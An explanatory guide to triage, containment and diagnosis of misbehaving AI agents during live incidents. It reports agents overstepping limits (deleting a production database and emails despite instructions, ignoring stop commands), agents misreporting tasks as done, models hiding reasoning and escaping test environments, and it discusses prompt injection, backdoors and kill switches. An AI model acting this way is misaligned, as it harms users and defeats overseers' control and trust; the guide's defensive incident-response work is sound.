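# Triage and Differential Diagnosis for Misbehaving AI Agents During Live Incidents

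## What a live agent incident is

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it use tools and take actions over many steps. For example, a support agent can look up an order and pay a refund, not just draft an answer as a support chatbot does. A live agent incident begins when a deployed agent starts doing harm, or appears to, and lasts until someone stops it. The responder, the person on duty who handles the incident, usually has to decide what to do before anyone knows the cause. The responder has two overlapping tasks, both named after medical practices. Triage means ranking the incident by urgency and choosing the first action. Differential diagnosis means listing the causes that could explain the signs, then using evidence to rule them in or out.

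An invented case shows why a live incident is hard to handle. An online shop runs a support agent that may refund up to $100 without a manager's approval. At ten past two on a Friday, it refunds a customer $480. Six minutes later it has paid twelve such refunds, totaling $5,760, and a finance clerk calls the engineer on duty. Her dashboard shows that the agent is answering quickly, the payments system is reporting no errors, and customers are rating their chats unusually well. Stopping the agent would cut off two hundred customers mid-conversation and leave some returns half processed. Leaving it on would cost about $58,000 an hour at the current rate.

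When a shop's AI agent makes a payment over its limit, the person responding has minutes to work out why, and the possible causes need very different repairs. Somebody may have changed the limit that morning. The payments tool may have a bug that turns a request for $48 into a payment of $480. A customer may have pasted in text containing instructions that the agent mistook for the shop's. Or the shop may have set everything up correctly, and the model exceeded the limit anyway.

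Similar incidents have been reported. *How to tackle agentic drift and build trust at scale* (Amla, 2026) mentions a customer service agent that began approving refunds against company policy, though this is a consulting executive's passing example, not an investigated case. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases reported in the press. The software company Replit's assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

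### How an agent works, and where a fault can enter

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent as a model that directs its own work in a loop. It plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. Many engineers call it the harness, and United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses that term for everything through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps state, resumes work and produces effects outside itself.

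The scaffold first assembles a text for the model to read, made up of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions for every conversation), the customer's message and any records that seem relevant. A mistake in the system prompt can affect every conversation at once. In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after a change to its system prompt (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*). The shop's $100 limit may exist only as a sentence in this text, or it may also exist in the payments software as a check that rejects larger amounts. The model will usually follow the sentence, but a working check enforces the limit whatever the model writes.

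The model then writes its next step, often after reasoning text that researchers call its chain of thought. Its only information about this customer is in the text it receives, which contains both the shop's instructions and the customer's words. This mixing makes room for prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in its input as if they came from its operator. The model can also misread an honest request or choose a bad action.

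To pay the refund, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names the refund tool, the order and the amount. The scaffold passes the request on, and the tool moves the money. The danger at this step lies in how much the tool permits. Ezell and colleagues cite an agent that had remote access to its user's computer, made unintended changes to the system and left the machine unusable.

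The tool then returns a result, which the scaffold adds to the text for the next round. If the scaffold drops part of the result, the model has to work without it. A coding agent, for example, may fail to fix a bug because it never sees all the error messages. Ezell and colleagues also describe a support agent that normally gives good advice based on a customer's order history. Sometimes a rate limit (a cap on how many requests a service accepts in a given time) blocks the lookup, and the agent falls back on generic answers, which from outside looks like a fault in the model.

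Many scaffolds also save notes for later runs. A false note, such as a claim that managers have waived the refund limit, can mislead the agent days later, even when every other input is correct. Errors can also carry forward within a single run, because each round's output becomes part of the next round's input, and an early error may show only many steps later. The trace is the ordered record of one run, with its inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results. In the shop's case, it would show whether the agent asked for $48 or $480.

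Anthropic argues that policy debate focuses on the model, even though an agent's behavior depends equally on the harness, the tools and the environment. As a model developer, Anthropic has an obvious interest in this view, but the blocked lookup and the missing error messages support it.

### Control incidents and near misses

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave one kind of live agent incident an official name. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which also sets out ten voluntary practices, defines an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed to define the task's scope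 or ensure human oversight. SI stands for super intelligence, the government's preferred term for AI. An incident can meet this definition without harming any outside party. A near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

The agencies use "uninstructed" to mean that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action. A footnote adds that actions count as instructed if they result from a prompt injection or from a model in which someone has deliberately planted a backdoor (a hidden behavior that a trigger sets off). The agencies therefore do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. The same twelve refunds, with the same losses, may or may not be a control incident depending on why the agent paid them, so responders need a diagnosis before they can apply the label.

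Another footnote distinguishes a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from the older term "cybersecurity incident", in which a system or its information is the target. One can cause the other, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being told to. A control incident need not involve hacking, and the agencies' examples include unauthorized financial transactions, which is the shop's problem. The agencies wrote mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and say only that the practices may also apply to deployers.

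Five months earlier, NIST had divided AI incidents differently. In *AI Incident Management*, their slides for a NIST workshop on May 14, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories. "AI under attack" covers adversaries who compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, such as through prompt injection or model theft. "Misuse or malfunction" covers harm from the use or failure of an AI system without such a compromise, including both a criminal using a model to help build a weapon and a model gaming its instructions. Raunak and Cihon describe AI as the object in the first category and the subject in the second. A control incident is narrower than the second category. It excludes the criminal's use of a model, because an adversary directed the action, and harmless-looking errors that breach no control.

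The entries below show roughly how the two schemes apply to the refunds. They are an interpretation of the definitions, and the agencies have not ruled on such a case.

| Why the shop paid the refunds | Control incident? | NIST's May 2026 split |
|---|---|---|
| Someone raised the limit by mistake | Probably not: the agent kept to the limit in force | Misuse or malfunction, if either |
| The tool paid ten times what the agent requested | No: the agent requested a permitted amount | Unclear; perhaps an ordinary software fault |
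| A customer's message carried hidden instructions | Not as the primary cause | AI under attack |
| The model exceeded a limit stated in its instructions | Yes, if significant | Misuse or malfunction |

The refunds in the top row could still qualify as a control incident if the shop had accidentally switched off the payment check and the agent's instructions still gave the $100 limit. The agencies' examples of control incidents include an agent "exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error".

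The split matters in practice because Raunak and Cihon planned separate guidance for each half, with updated cybersecurity practices for attacks and new recommendations for misuse and malfunction. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin on the workshop's findings, keeps the split and adds "unintended actions" to the second half. But a responder can't use the category to choose guidance before knowing the cause, and at 2:16 the engineer can see that money is leaving but not why.

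### How it differs from an ordinary outage

In an agent incident, error counts are less likely to climb than in a website outage, engineers are less likely to be able to reproduce the fault, and restarting or rolling back to the previous version is less likely to end the harm.

Reproducing the fault is hard because the agent may act differently when it is run again. Language models normally pick each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the model always take the most probable token, but identical requests often still get different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round when they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes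 many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size varies with the load, which can change the order of additions inside the model. The resulting small difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

*Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical requests to Qwen3-235B at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. When the arithmetic routines performed operations in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. This fix somewhat reduces performance, and a team that rents its model from a provider may have no say in whether the provider applies it.

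An agent has more ways to diverge, because its tools and surroundings also change between runs. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes that an agent that succeeds at a task once may fail the next time. To measure this consistency, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and score it (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it does each half the time. An agent that keeps to the refund limit in nine runs out of ten would score 0.64. They also compare the actions in each run, since two runs can reach the same outcome in different ways. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

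A clean rerun is therefore weak evidence. If the fault appears in one run out of ten, a single rerun will look fine 90% of the time, and five independent reruns will all look fine 59% of the time.

The dashboard stays green because each refund is a successful transaction. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied a personal-assistant agent system that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and had 4,286 software tests and 827 governance checks. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while every automated indicator stayed green, for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the system's output caught roughly 70% of these silent failures. In one case, a logging bug saved an error page where the model expected news, and the user received a routine digest in which the model analyzed a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened.

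Wu's study covers one system with one operator, who also classified the incidents, and includes only failures that had a silent phase, so it cannot show how common such failures are. But it shows that an agent can turn an error into fluent, plausible text, which conventional software seldom does, and that a finance clerk may well notice a failure before it appears on the dashboard.

Restarting an agent may not end the harm, because its actions reach systems that its operator does not run. The refunded money, for example, is already in customers' bank accounts. In much graver cases, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed in the summer of 2026 that models had got out of test environments and into real organizations' systems. OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. According to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier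 AI systems* (2026), many of the companies' own researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes were possible. Containment means stopping harm from continuing or spreading, whether or not anyone understands its cause. When the harm reaches outside systems, containment needs the help of outsiders, who also hold some of the evidence.

Finally, the agent's permissions can let it affect the records that a responder would use to judge it, even without bad intent. An agent that can write to the disk where its logs are stored can delete them while clearing space. It also writes the notes in its own memory and often the entries in the customer's file. The chain of thought is the model's own output too, and research by Baker and others, cited by Ezell and colleagues, found that penalizing models for reasoning about cheating can lead them to hide the behavior. Records that the agent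 cannot write to, such as the bank's list of payments in the shop's case, deserve more trust.

### Three traditions that have met the problem before

Security incident response offers a series of steps and a habit of assuming that someone hostile may be involved. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the first revision since 2012 of the field's main US guide, NIST's Special Publication 800-61. *AIR* (2026) builds the steps into the agent's own loop, with software that detects an incident, contains it, recovers from it and removes the cause. This approach best fits the planted-instructions explanation and is less useful when the system under investigation is itself the source of the trouble. NIST now lists an update of the guide as future work.

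Site reliability engineering is the discipline of keeping large online services running. It contributes rehearsed ways to restore service quickly and the postmortem, a written review of an incident's timeline, its causes and the changes to make. Wu also credits it with the principle that operational knowledge must be engineered rather than remembered. Because it relies heavily on telemetry, the records a running system produces about its own activity, a dashboard that stays green during an incident is a particular problem for it.

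Clinical diagnosis has the most developed method for acting under uncertainty. An emergency doctor treating a patient with chest pain starts treatment before the cause is certain, checks early for the causes that kill quickly, and considers how much more probable each test result is under one illness than another. Doctors can also draw on long records of how often a given symptom indicates a given disease. Responders to agent incidents have few comparable records. Ezell and colleagues point out that current AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material such as the agent's chain of thought.

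## Triage and containment before the cause is known

Emergency departments decide whom to treat first before they know what is wrong with anyone. Most in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale dating from 1998. *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (Wolf, Ceci and colleagues) describes four decisions that a triage nurse makes in order. The nurse first asks whether the patient needs lifesaving treatment at once, such as help with breathing. If so, the patient is level 1. If not, the nurse asks whether the situation is high-risk, or whether the patient is newly confused or in severe pain or distress. Any of these makes the patient level 2. For the remaining patients, the nurse estimates how many types of resource the visit will take, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous fluids. Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. Finally, the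 nurse checks the vital signs and may assign a more urgent level if, for example, an adult's heart rate is above 100.

Nurses often assign the wrong triage level. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, analyzed 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in Northern California from 2016 to 2020. They judged each level by the care the patient later received. For instance, a level 2 patient who used fewer than two types of resource counted as over-triaged, and a level 3 patient who needed a critical intervention counted as under-triaged. By this measure, nurses misjudged 32.2% of visits, over-triaging 28.9% and under-triaging 3.3%.

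The 3.3% is less reassuring than it looks, because few patients are critically ill. Of those who needed a critical intervention, nurses had put only 65.9% in the top two levels. Sax and colleagues warn that reducing one kind of error may increase the other. Their figures apply to the fourth version of the index, which a fifth has since replaced.

A follow-up study, *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025), covered 5,929 patients with a brain bleed, a torn aorta or a major heart attack. Under-triaged patients with a torn aorta waited 8.9 minutes longer for a scan order and 64 minutes longer for admission or transfer. Nurses gave 16% of heart attack patients a middle priority, but under-triage changed the time to their first electrocardiogram order by less than a minute, probably because all 21 departments had a standing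 rule for triage nurses to get electrocardiograms done quickly. An online shop could have a similar rule that freezes refunds after the third payment over the limit, however serious anyone thinks the incident is.

### Sorting an agent incident

A responder can follow the same order as the nurse's questions, with danger first and resources later. AI Investigations' *First Hours* (2026) is a playbook, a written sequence of checks and actions, for the first four hours of an agent incident. It is an early draft based on public accounts of past incidents and describes itself as "not yet battle-tested". It puts physical danger to people before everything else, including evidence, followed by irreversible data loss, loss of money and damage to reputation, in that order.

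If nobody is in physical danger, the responder needs to know whether the harm is continuing. In the shop's case it is, at one refund every thirty seconds. An agent that sent one wrong email an hour ago and has done nothing since is a lower priority, even if the email was embarrassing.

The responder then asks whether the harm can be undone, and for how long. A deleted email may sit in a trash folder for about 30 days. A refund that is easy to cancel this afternoon may be nearly impossible to recover next week. AI Investigations therefore advises responders to work first on whatever will become irreversible soonest.

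What the agent can reach depends on its permissions, not on what it has done so far. If the shop's agent can also change delivery addresses and read stored customer details, the possible harm is much larger than $5,760. AI Investigations recommends listing every account, credential and tool the agent holds, then checking the list against the actual settings, because operators routinely underestimate how much access they have granted.

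The last question about danger is whether other agents are affected. Agents often share a system prompt, a memory store or a set of credentials, so a fault in one may already be in others. If the twelve refunds went to twelve customers in separate conversations, the engineer should assume that other agents have the same fault until she learns otherwise.

Counting resources helps only after that. The refund problem needs someone from the payments team and perhaps someone from security. A problem confined to one test account may need nobody else.

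US guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA gives responders little help with the final ranking. The agencies tell organizations to set criteria and severity scores before an incident, and mention the agent's actions and their impact as factors, but leave the scores to future work.

### The stop threshold

A severity level tells a responder how urgent the decision is, but she still has to decide whether to stop the agent. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out the arithmetic for a similar choice, whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give their result as

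P = 1 / (1 + B/H)

where *P* is the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat, *B* is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and *H* is the net harm of treating one who does not.

The same reasoning gives a stop threshold for an agent, which is the probability of serious harm above which stopping the agent costs less than letting it run. Let *p* be the probability that the agent will do serious harm if it keeps running. Let *C* be the cost of a needless stop and *B* the net loss that a justified stop avoids. Stopping then brings an expected gain of *pB* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. The gain is larger when

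p > C / (B + C)

which is the doctors' formula with *C* in place of *H*.

Suppose that stopping the shop's agent costs $20,000 in lost sales and muddled returns, whether or not the stop is justified, and that a real fault would cost $1 million if nobody stepped in. At $58,000 an hour, losses would reach $1 million in about 17 hours, or by Saturday morning. A justified stop saves $1 million and costs $20,000, so *B* is $980,000. The threshold is 20,000 / (980,000 + 20,000), or 2%.

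A 2% threshold means accepting many false alarms. If the engineer stopped the agent fifty times at exactly 2%, she would expect 49 of the stops to be needless, at a total cost of $980,000, and the one justified stop to save the same amount. For the same reason, a hospital can reasonably tolerate far more over-triage than under-triage. A manager who looks only at the needless stops will think the responder overreacts, because he isn't counting the loss that the justified stop prevented.

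The threshold changes a good deal with the stakes, as these invented cases show.

| Situation | Cost of a needless stop (C) | Net loss avoided (B) | Stop threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's agent, as above | $20,000 | $980,000 | 2% |
| The shop could recover half the money later | $20,000 | $480,000 | 4% |
| The agent could also erase the only copy of records worth $9 million | $20,000 | $9,980,000 | 0.2% |
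| Stopping the agent interrupts a critical service | $500,000 | $500,000 | 50% |

The threshold for acting is lower when the possible harm can't be undone. Doctors make similar adjustments. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

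Switching off an agent that schedules ambulances or adjusts a chemical process may endanger people within minutes. If stopping the agent would cause as much harm as it would prevent, *B* falls to zero and no probability justifies stopping. The responder then needs a gentler action, such as limiting the agent to recommendations that a person approves, or handing its work to a backup system. Both are much easier if prepared before an incident, which is therefore the best time to lower *C*.

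The formula also assumes that stopping the agent prevents all the remaining harm. Djulbegovic and colleagues give a version for partly effective treatments that is easy to adapt. If a stop prevents a fraction *r* of a total loss *L*, and costs *C* whether or not there is harm to prevent, the threshold is *C*/(*rL*). A stop that prevents only a quarter of the $1 million loss has a threshold of 8%, so a late or incomplete stop needs stronger evidence than an early, complete one.

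They also warn against double counting an outcome in both the probability and the loss. Suppose the engineer thinks half of all refund faults fix themselves before much money is lost. She can use that to lower *p* or *B*, but lowering both would make her wait too long.

Doctors seldom use the threshold model, partly because its answers often seem implausibly far from what they do in practice. Engineers may seldom use it for agents either, since few organizations know their *C* or *B* precisely. But rough numbers are often enough. An engineer who thinks the risk is between 10% and 40% doesn't need to know whether the threshold is 1% or 4%. She does need a defensible estimate of *p*, which she should revise as evidence arrives.

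### What each action stops, and what it destroys

"Stopping the agent" can mean several actions, each with its own drawbacks and therefore its own threshold for use. AI Investigations ranks four of them from mildest to most severe, starting with revoking credentials and ending with killing the process, and recommends the mildest one that stops the harm. Removing write access, so that the agent can look things up but not change them, is milder than all four and should be added as the first step.

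| Action | Harm it stops | What can continue | Evidence at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove write access | Changes through the restricted tools, such as refunds | Reading data; changes through other tools | Almost none |
| Revoke credentials | Actions through every account the responder knows about | Changes to local files; use of accounts that nobody listed | Little, because the process keeps its memory |
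| Block the network | Contact between that machine and the outside world | Damage to local files; jobs on other machines | Logs that the machine sends elsewhere |
| Pause with state saved | Everything the process was doing | Jobs and sub-agents elsewhere | Little if the saved copy is complete, though open connections may drop |
| Kill the process | The same as a pause, but for good | Jobs and sub-agents elsewhere | The text the model was working from and everything else in memory |

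The shop's engineer could start by switching off the refund tool in the payments system, not just in the agent's instructions. The agent could then still answer questions about deliveries, and two hundred customers could continue their conversations. She should keep watching, because an agent whose call is refused may try another tool.

Revoking credentials at the service that issued them, such as the bank or the email provider, is better than deleting them from the agent's machine, because deletion leaves any copies elsewhere usable. Revocation leaves the agent running but unable to act through those accounts, and a responder can still examine its memory.

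Blocking the network is blunter, but it can stop data from leaving even when nobody knows which account the agent is using. If an outside provider hosts the model, the block also cuts the agent off from it, so the agent's loop stops at its next step. But a script the agent has already started on the machine may keep deleting files.

Pausing the process stops it but keeps its memory intact. On a virtual machine, the responder can also take a snapshot, a saved copy of the whole machine, to study later. Killing the process destroys the context window (the text the model was working from), which AI Investigations calls "often the only record of why it acted". The loss is smaller if the scaffold has already saved a full trace elsewhere, but the responder may not know whether it has. If she must kill the process, she should photograph the screen first and write down the time and who made the decision.

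When harm is spreading to outside systems, one of the gentlest actions on the ladder may be the most effective. For example, killing the agent's process won't stop a cloud job that uses the agent's bank credentials, but revoking those credentials will.

Some of these controls can work without a responder. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, tested an external kill switch with a cap on the number of steps, a spending limit, a pause that waits for human approval, and a breaker for agents stuck in a loop. Hemingway recommends making such controls "fail closed", so that the agent stops if the control breaks. That suits the refund agent, but stopping the ambulance scheduler would cause an emergency unless a backup took over.

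### Ignored stop commands and leftover jobs

Unlike telling an agent to stop, the actions in the table don't depend on the agent's cooperation. Telling an agent to stop failed in February 2026 for Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She had connected the personal agent OpenClaw to her main inbox after weeks of good behavior on a test inbox. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she told it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it deleted more than 200. She could not stop it remotely, so she ran to the computer it was running on.

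Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, which shortens earlier text to make room for new text (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1542*, 2026). AI Investigations points out that this explanation is the operator's own reconstruction. Whatever the cause, repeated commands to stop did not work, and she ended the run at the machine itself.

A stop message sent through the chat is more text for the model to read. The model may not see it until the current tool call finishes, and may then give it less weight than its task. AI Investigations suggests sending the message once while taking firmer action, because the agent's response is useful evidence whether or not it stops.

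Large AI companies can also be slow to stop an agent. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from a training sandbox. At the shop's rate of loss, 2.5 hours would cost $144,000. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of agent security, proposes time-to-contain as a standard measure, which would at least let organizations compare their drills with their real incidents.

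That clock should keep running after the main process stops, because the agent may have created scheduled tasks, cloud jobs, new accounts or sub-agents (agents it starts to do part of its work). AI in Testing Daily's *Cross-Layer Cancellation and Orphaned Execution Fencing in Agentic Testing* (2026) warns that sub-agents and background commands often keep running after the screen shows "cancelled". In the shop's case, refund requests already queued could still go out after the engineer has killed the agent.

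Hema Raju Barri and Chandana Charitha Peddinti have proposed a five-stage shutdown. According to AI in Testing Daily, the operator revokes permission for the whole tree of tasks, cancels the main agent, cancels its child agents, blocks late writes to storage, and then collects proof that everything has ended. Permission is revoked first because the child agents could otherwise keep acting with valid permissions and no supervision after the main agent stopped. Sajjad Khan's SoundGate, a tool that blocks writes by parallel tasks after a cancellation, adds only about a millisecond to each write.

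Any instructions an attacker planted may also outlast the shutdown. Dehghantanha lists places where a compromise can persist, including the agent's memory, its access tokens, its working folder, the index of documents it searches, and other agents. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend mapping these routes in advance, especially ways an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored. Responders then have a list to check.

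### Automatic detection and containment: the AIR study

A finance clerk noticed the shop's refunds after six minutes, and software could have detected them sooner. The most detailed test of automated response so far is *AIR*, by Zibo Xiao, Jun Sun and Junjie Chen. Their system uses rules written in ordinary language. Each rule has a trigger that names a tool, a check that describes a harmful condition, and a remedy for the agent to carry out. In one example, the harmful condition is that the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, and the remedy is to delete the copy and look for others.

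After each tool call, the agent itself runs the relevant checks on the current state of its environment. If a check detects an incident, the agent carries out the remedy and abandons its task. It then writes a new rule that blocks similar plans in future runs.

The researchers gave risky tasks to three kinds of agent, all running GPT-5. One wrote and ran code, one operated a simulated home and one used a web browser. The agents caused 757 incidents, and the system detected 729 of them (96%). On average, it took 7 to 12 seconds to recognize an incident and another 11 to 26 seconds to contain it and clean up. These times are for single steps in a test environment, so they aren't directly comparable to OpenAI's 2.5 hours. The detection times, at least, are well within the roughly thirty seconds between the shop's refunds.

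When the researchers removed the prewritten remedy and left the agent to work out its own, the success rate fell from 92% to 81% in the simulated home and from 98% to 77% in the browser. The new blocking rules also reduced incidents, which fell from 54 to 6 and then to none over three runs of the same 100 coding tasks. This is strong evidence that the rules prevent repeats of a known problem, but weaker evidence that they would prevent a new one.

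The system raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks. This is encouraging, but a system with a 3% false-alarm rate could produce the same result, and at that rate a shop with 10,000 conversations a day would get 300 false alarms a day. The browser agent also failed 27 of its 35 safe tasks for unrelated reasons, so the test included few complete runs of its normal work. The checks made safe tasks take about 1.4 times as long.

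A fast response does not help when the first action does the damage. The researchers judged that no remedy could apply in 18 of the 25 categories of coding incident, including deleting files and posting private files online. Those categories account for 445 of the 567 coding incidents. The system checks after the tool has acted, so it could stop the shop's second wrong refund but not the first. A limit inside the payments tool would stop both refunds.

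The agent judges and repairs its own behavior, so whatever distorted its actions may also distort the check. Some remedies also destroy evidence of the cause. Under the rule for phishing emails, the agent deletes the message, which may be the best proof that someone planted instructions. Moving the email to a folder the agent cannot open would contain it just as well and keep it for investigators.

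### Whether to contain first and diagnose second

An engineer who suspects an agent is misbehaving can spend ten minutes looking at the traces before deciding whether to stop it. The 2% threshold leaves out this option because it compares only stopping the agent now with never stopping it. Almost any serious suspicion exceeds the threshold, but this gives less support than it seems to for the common advice to responders to contain first and diagnose second.

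At the shop's rate, ten minutes of delay costs $9,600 if the refunds are wrong. A needless stop still costs $20,000. If ten minutes would settle the question, stopping at once is worthwhile only when *p* exceeds 20,000 / (9,600 + 20,000), or 68%. If the agent might instead erase the shop's records during those ten minutes, the full $980,000 would be at stake and the threshold would be 2% again. The threshold therefore depends on how much of the loss would occur during the investigation.

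Pauker and Kassirer addressed the same question in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, test first between the two, and treat without testing above the higher one. The 68% corresponds to the higher threshold. It would be lower if the ten-minute look were less reliable, because waiting for a doubtful answer is less worthwhile.

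A check isn't worth any delay if no result could change the decision. A National Academies Press volume describes an exercise test after which the probability of disease would be 98% if the result were abnormal and 76% if it were normal. Many doctors would skip the test because they would do the same thing either way. If the engineer would switch off refunds whether the cause was a bug or a planted instruction, she doesn't need to find out which first.

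Acting at once is easier to justify when the action is cheaper. If switching off only the refund tool costs $1,000 by annoying customers, the risk needed to justify doing it before a ten-minute investigation drops to about 9%. Twelve identical payments at nearly five times the limit put the risk well above that. She can turn off refunds immediately and keep the agent talking to customers while she investigates.

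Early containment can also alert an attacker who still has another way in. In September 2020, CISA and its foreign counterparts warned against common missteps in responding to break-ins, including blocking an attacker's infrastructure or resetting credentials too early, according to TechTarget. For an agent, this risk matters if a person is steering it through planted instructions, and much less if the cause is a wrong setting. The responder doesn't yet know which it is, so they have reason to check for other routes in before resetting credentials, if the harm is slow enough to allow it.

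Route Fifty's *CISA, International Counterparts Highlight Mistakes Organizations Make After a Cyber Intrusion* (2020) reports that the same advice lists failure to preserve logs as a mistake and recommends keeping critical logs for at least a year. For an agent, the most useful records may exist only while it is running. AI Investigations suggests watching a harmful agent for 60 seconds before acting, if that is safe, because what it does next is evidence. At the shop, that minute would cost about $960 in refunds. This would be worthwhile if nobody had saved the traces, but the engineer already has twelve refunds to study and would learn little from two more.

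## Possible causes and how to tell them apart

The engineer has switched off refunds, but she can't switch them back on safely until she knows why the agent overpaid. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, traces a model's odd behavior to its data, training goal, architecture, surrounding system and context, and adds that these often interact. Someone on duty needs a list based on what she can check and repair. Eight causes cover most cases:

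1. wrong instructions, permissions or environment
2. a faulty tool or bad data
3. a changed model, or changed serving software (the programs that run the model and return its answers)
4. hostile input or stolen credentials
5. confusion or lack of skill
6. a knowing breach of a limit, to finish the task or score well
7. behavior picked up from other agents
8. a harmful aim of the model's own

Responders can narrow the list quickly by checking when the trouble began and how many agents have it. The patterns below are rules of thumb that follow from how each cause works, and nobody seems to have measured how often they hold.

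### Faults outside the model's choices

A wrong setting causes trouble from the agent's first day or from the moment someone introduces it, and it affects every run that uses it. If somebody typed $1,000 instead of $100 as the refund limit, the traces will show the agent following its instructions. An instruction can also be wrong because it is incomplete. In *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, twenty researchers tested live agents for two weeks. One agent, told to check its email and respond when appropriate, kept answering the same messages because nobody had given it a stopping condition. Its operators eventually restricted it to unread mail.

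An agent can cause harm while following reasonable instructions if its environment contains a hazard. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) studied 72 incidents that caused real-world harm. In 62 of them, there was no attacker, and an agent doing its assigned task missed an ordinary hazard. The researchers rebuilt reported incidents offline in two versions that differed only in the cause blamed for the incident. In their reconstruction of the Replit database deletion, the software tests ran on a database shared with the live site. Current models wiped the live data in about half of those runs, but in none of the 15 runs where the tests used a temporary database. Replacing the model would have been a mistake, because the new one would have run in the same environment with the same shared database.

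A faulty tool affects every agent that uses it, whichever model they run on. The trace shows a sensible request followed by a wrong result, so the quickest check is to compare what the agent asked for with what the bank paid. If the bank paid ten times as much, the payments team has a bug to fix. Telling the agent to request a tenth of each refund would appear to work, but once someone repaired the tool, every customer would get a tenth of what they were owed. The responder should take the result from the tool's own records, because Shapira and colleagues found that several agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the system contradicted them.

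A change to the model tends to affect many unrelated tasks at once. CSET gives two examples from OpenAI. A training change made ChatGPT more sycophantic in April 2025, and two training processes together made GPT models mention goblins unusually often in April 2026. The serving software can also change behavior while the model stays the same. This may affect only some requests, as faults at Anthropic did in 2025.

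From the shop's side, a new model version and a new setting can look identical, because both start suddenly and spread widely. To tell them apart, the engineer can work in an isolated copy, first restoring the old settings with the new model, then restoring the old model with the new settings. She should run each combination several times, since one clean rerun proves little. If the old model behaves well with the current settings, she can roll back without knowing what went wrong inside the new one. OpenAI itself offered only a hypothesis about the sycophancy. Ezell and colleagues report that it thought changes that had each looked beneficial might have caused the problem in combination.

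Hostile input affects only agents that have read a particular message, page or stored note, and the trace often shows an abrupt change of purpose just afterward. The engineer should search everything the agent read before the first bad refund for text that matches what it then did. If credentials were stolen, the bank's list will contain refunds for which no trace has a tool call, because the thief never used the agent. Restarting the agent with a new model would not help in either case, because the new model would read the same planted text and the thief would still have access.

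The opposite mistake, assuming an attack when there is none, may be more common. Wang and colleagues found that, for all five models they tested, their replications without an attacker caused more harm than those with prompt injection. Defenses that look for injected instructions can't help with incidents that don't involve any.

### Faults in what the model does

Confusion tends to appear intermittently, on unusual requests or late in long runs, and may vanish when someone reruns the task. The trace often shows that the agent misread a fact or forgot a rule, and the agent may report its action openly. An agent is more likely to be knowingly breaking a rule when it can't finish the task honestly or when a score depends on the result. In its trace, the agent may mention the rule and then argue that it doesn't apply.

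*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) distinguishes harm that an agent intended as a goal from harm it caused by mistake while pursuing a harmless goal. Its grading rubric has a reviewer read the chain of thought to judge which occurred. This is quick, but the chain of thought may leave out what drove the action.

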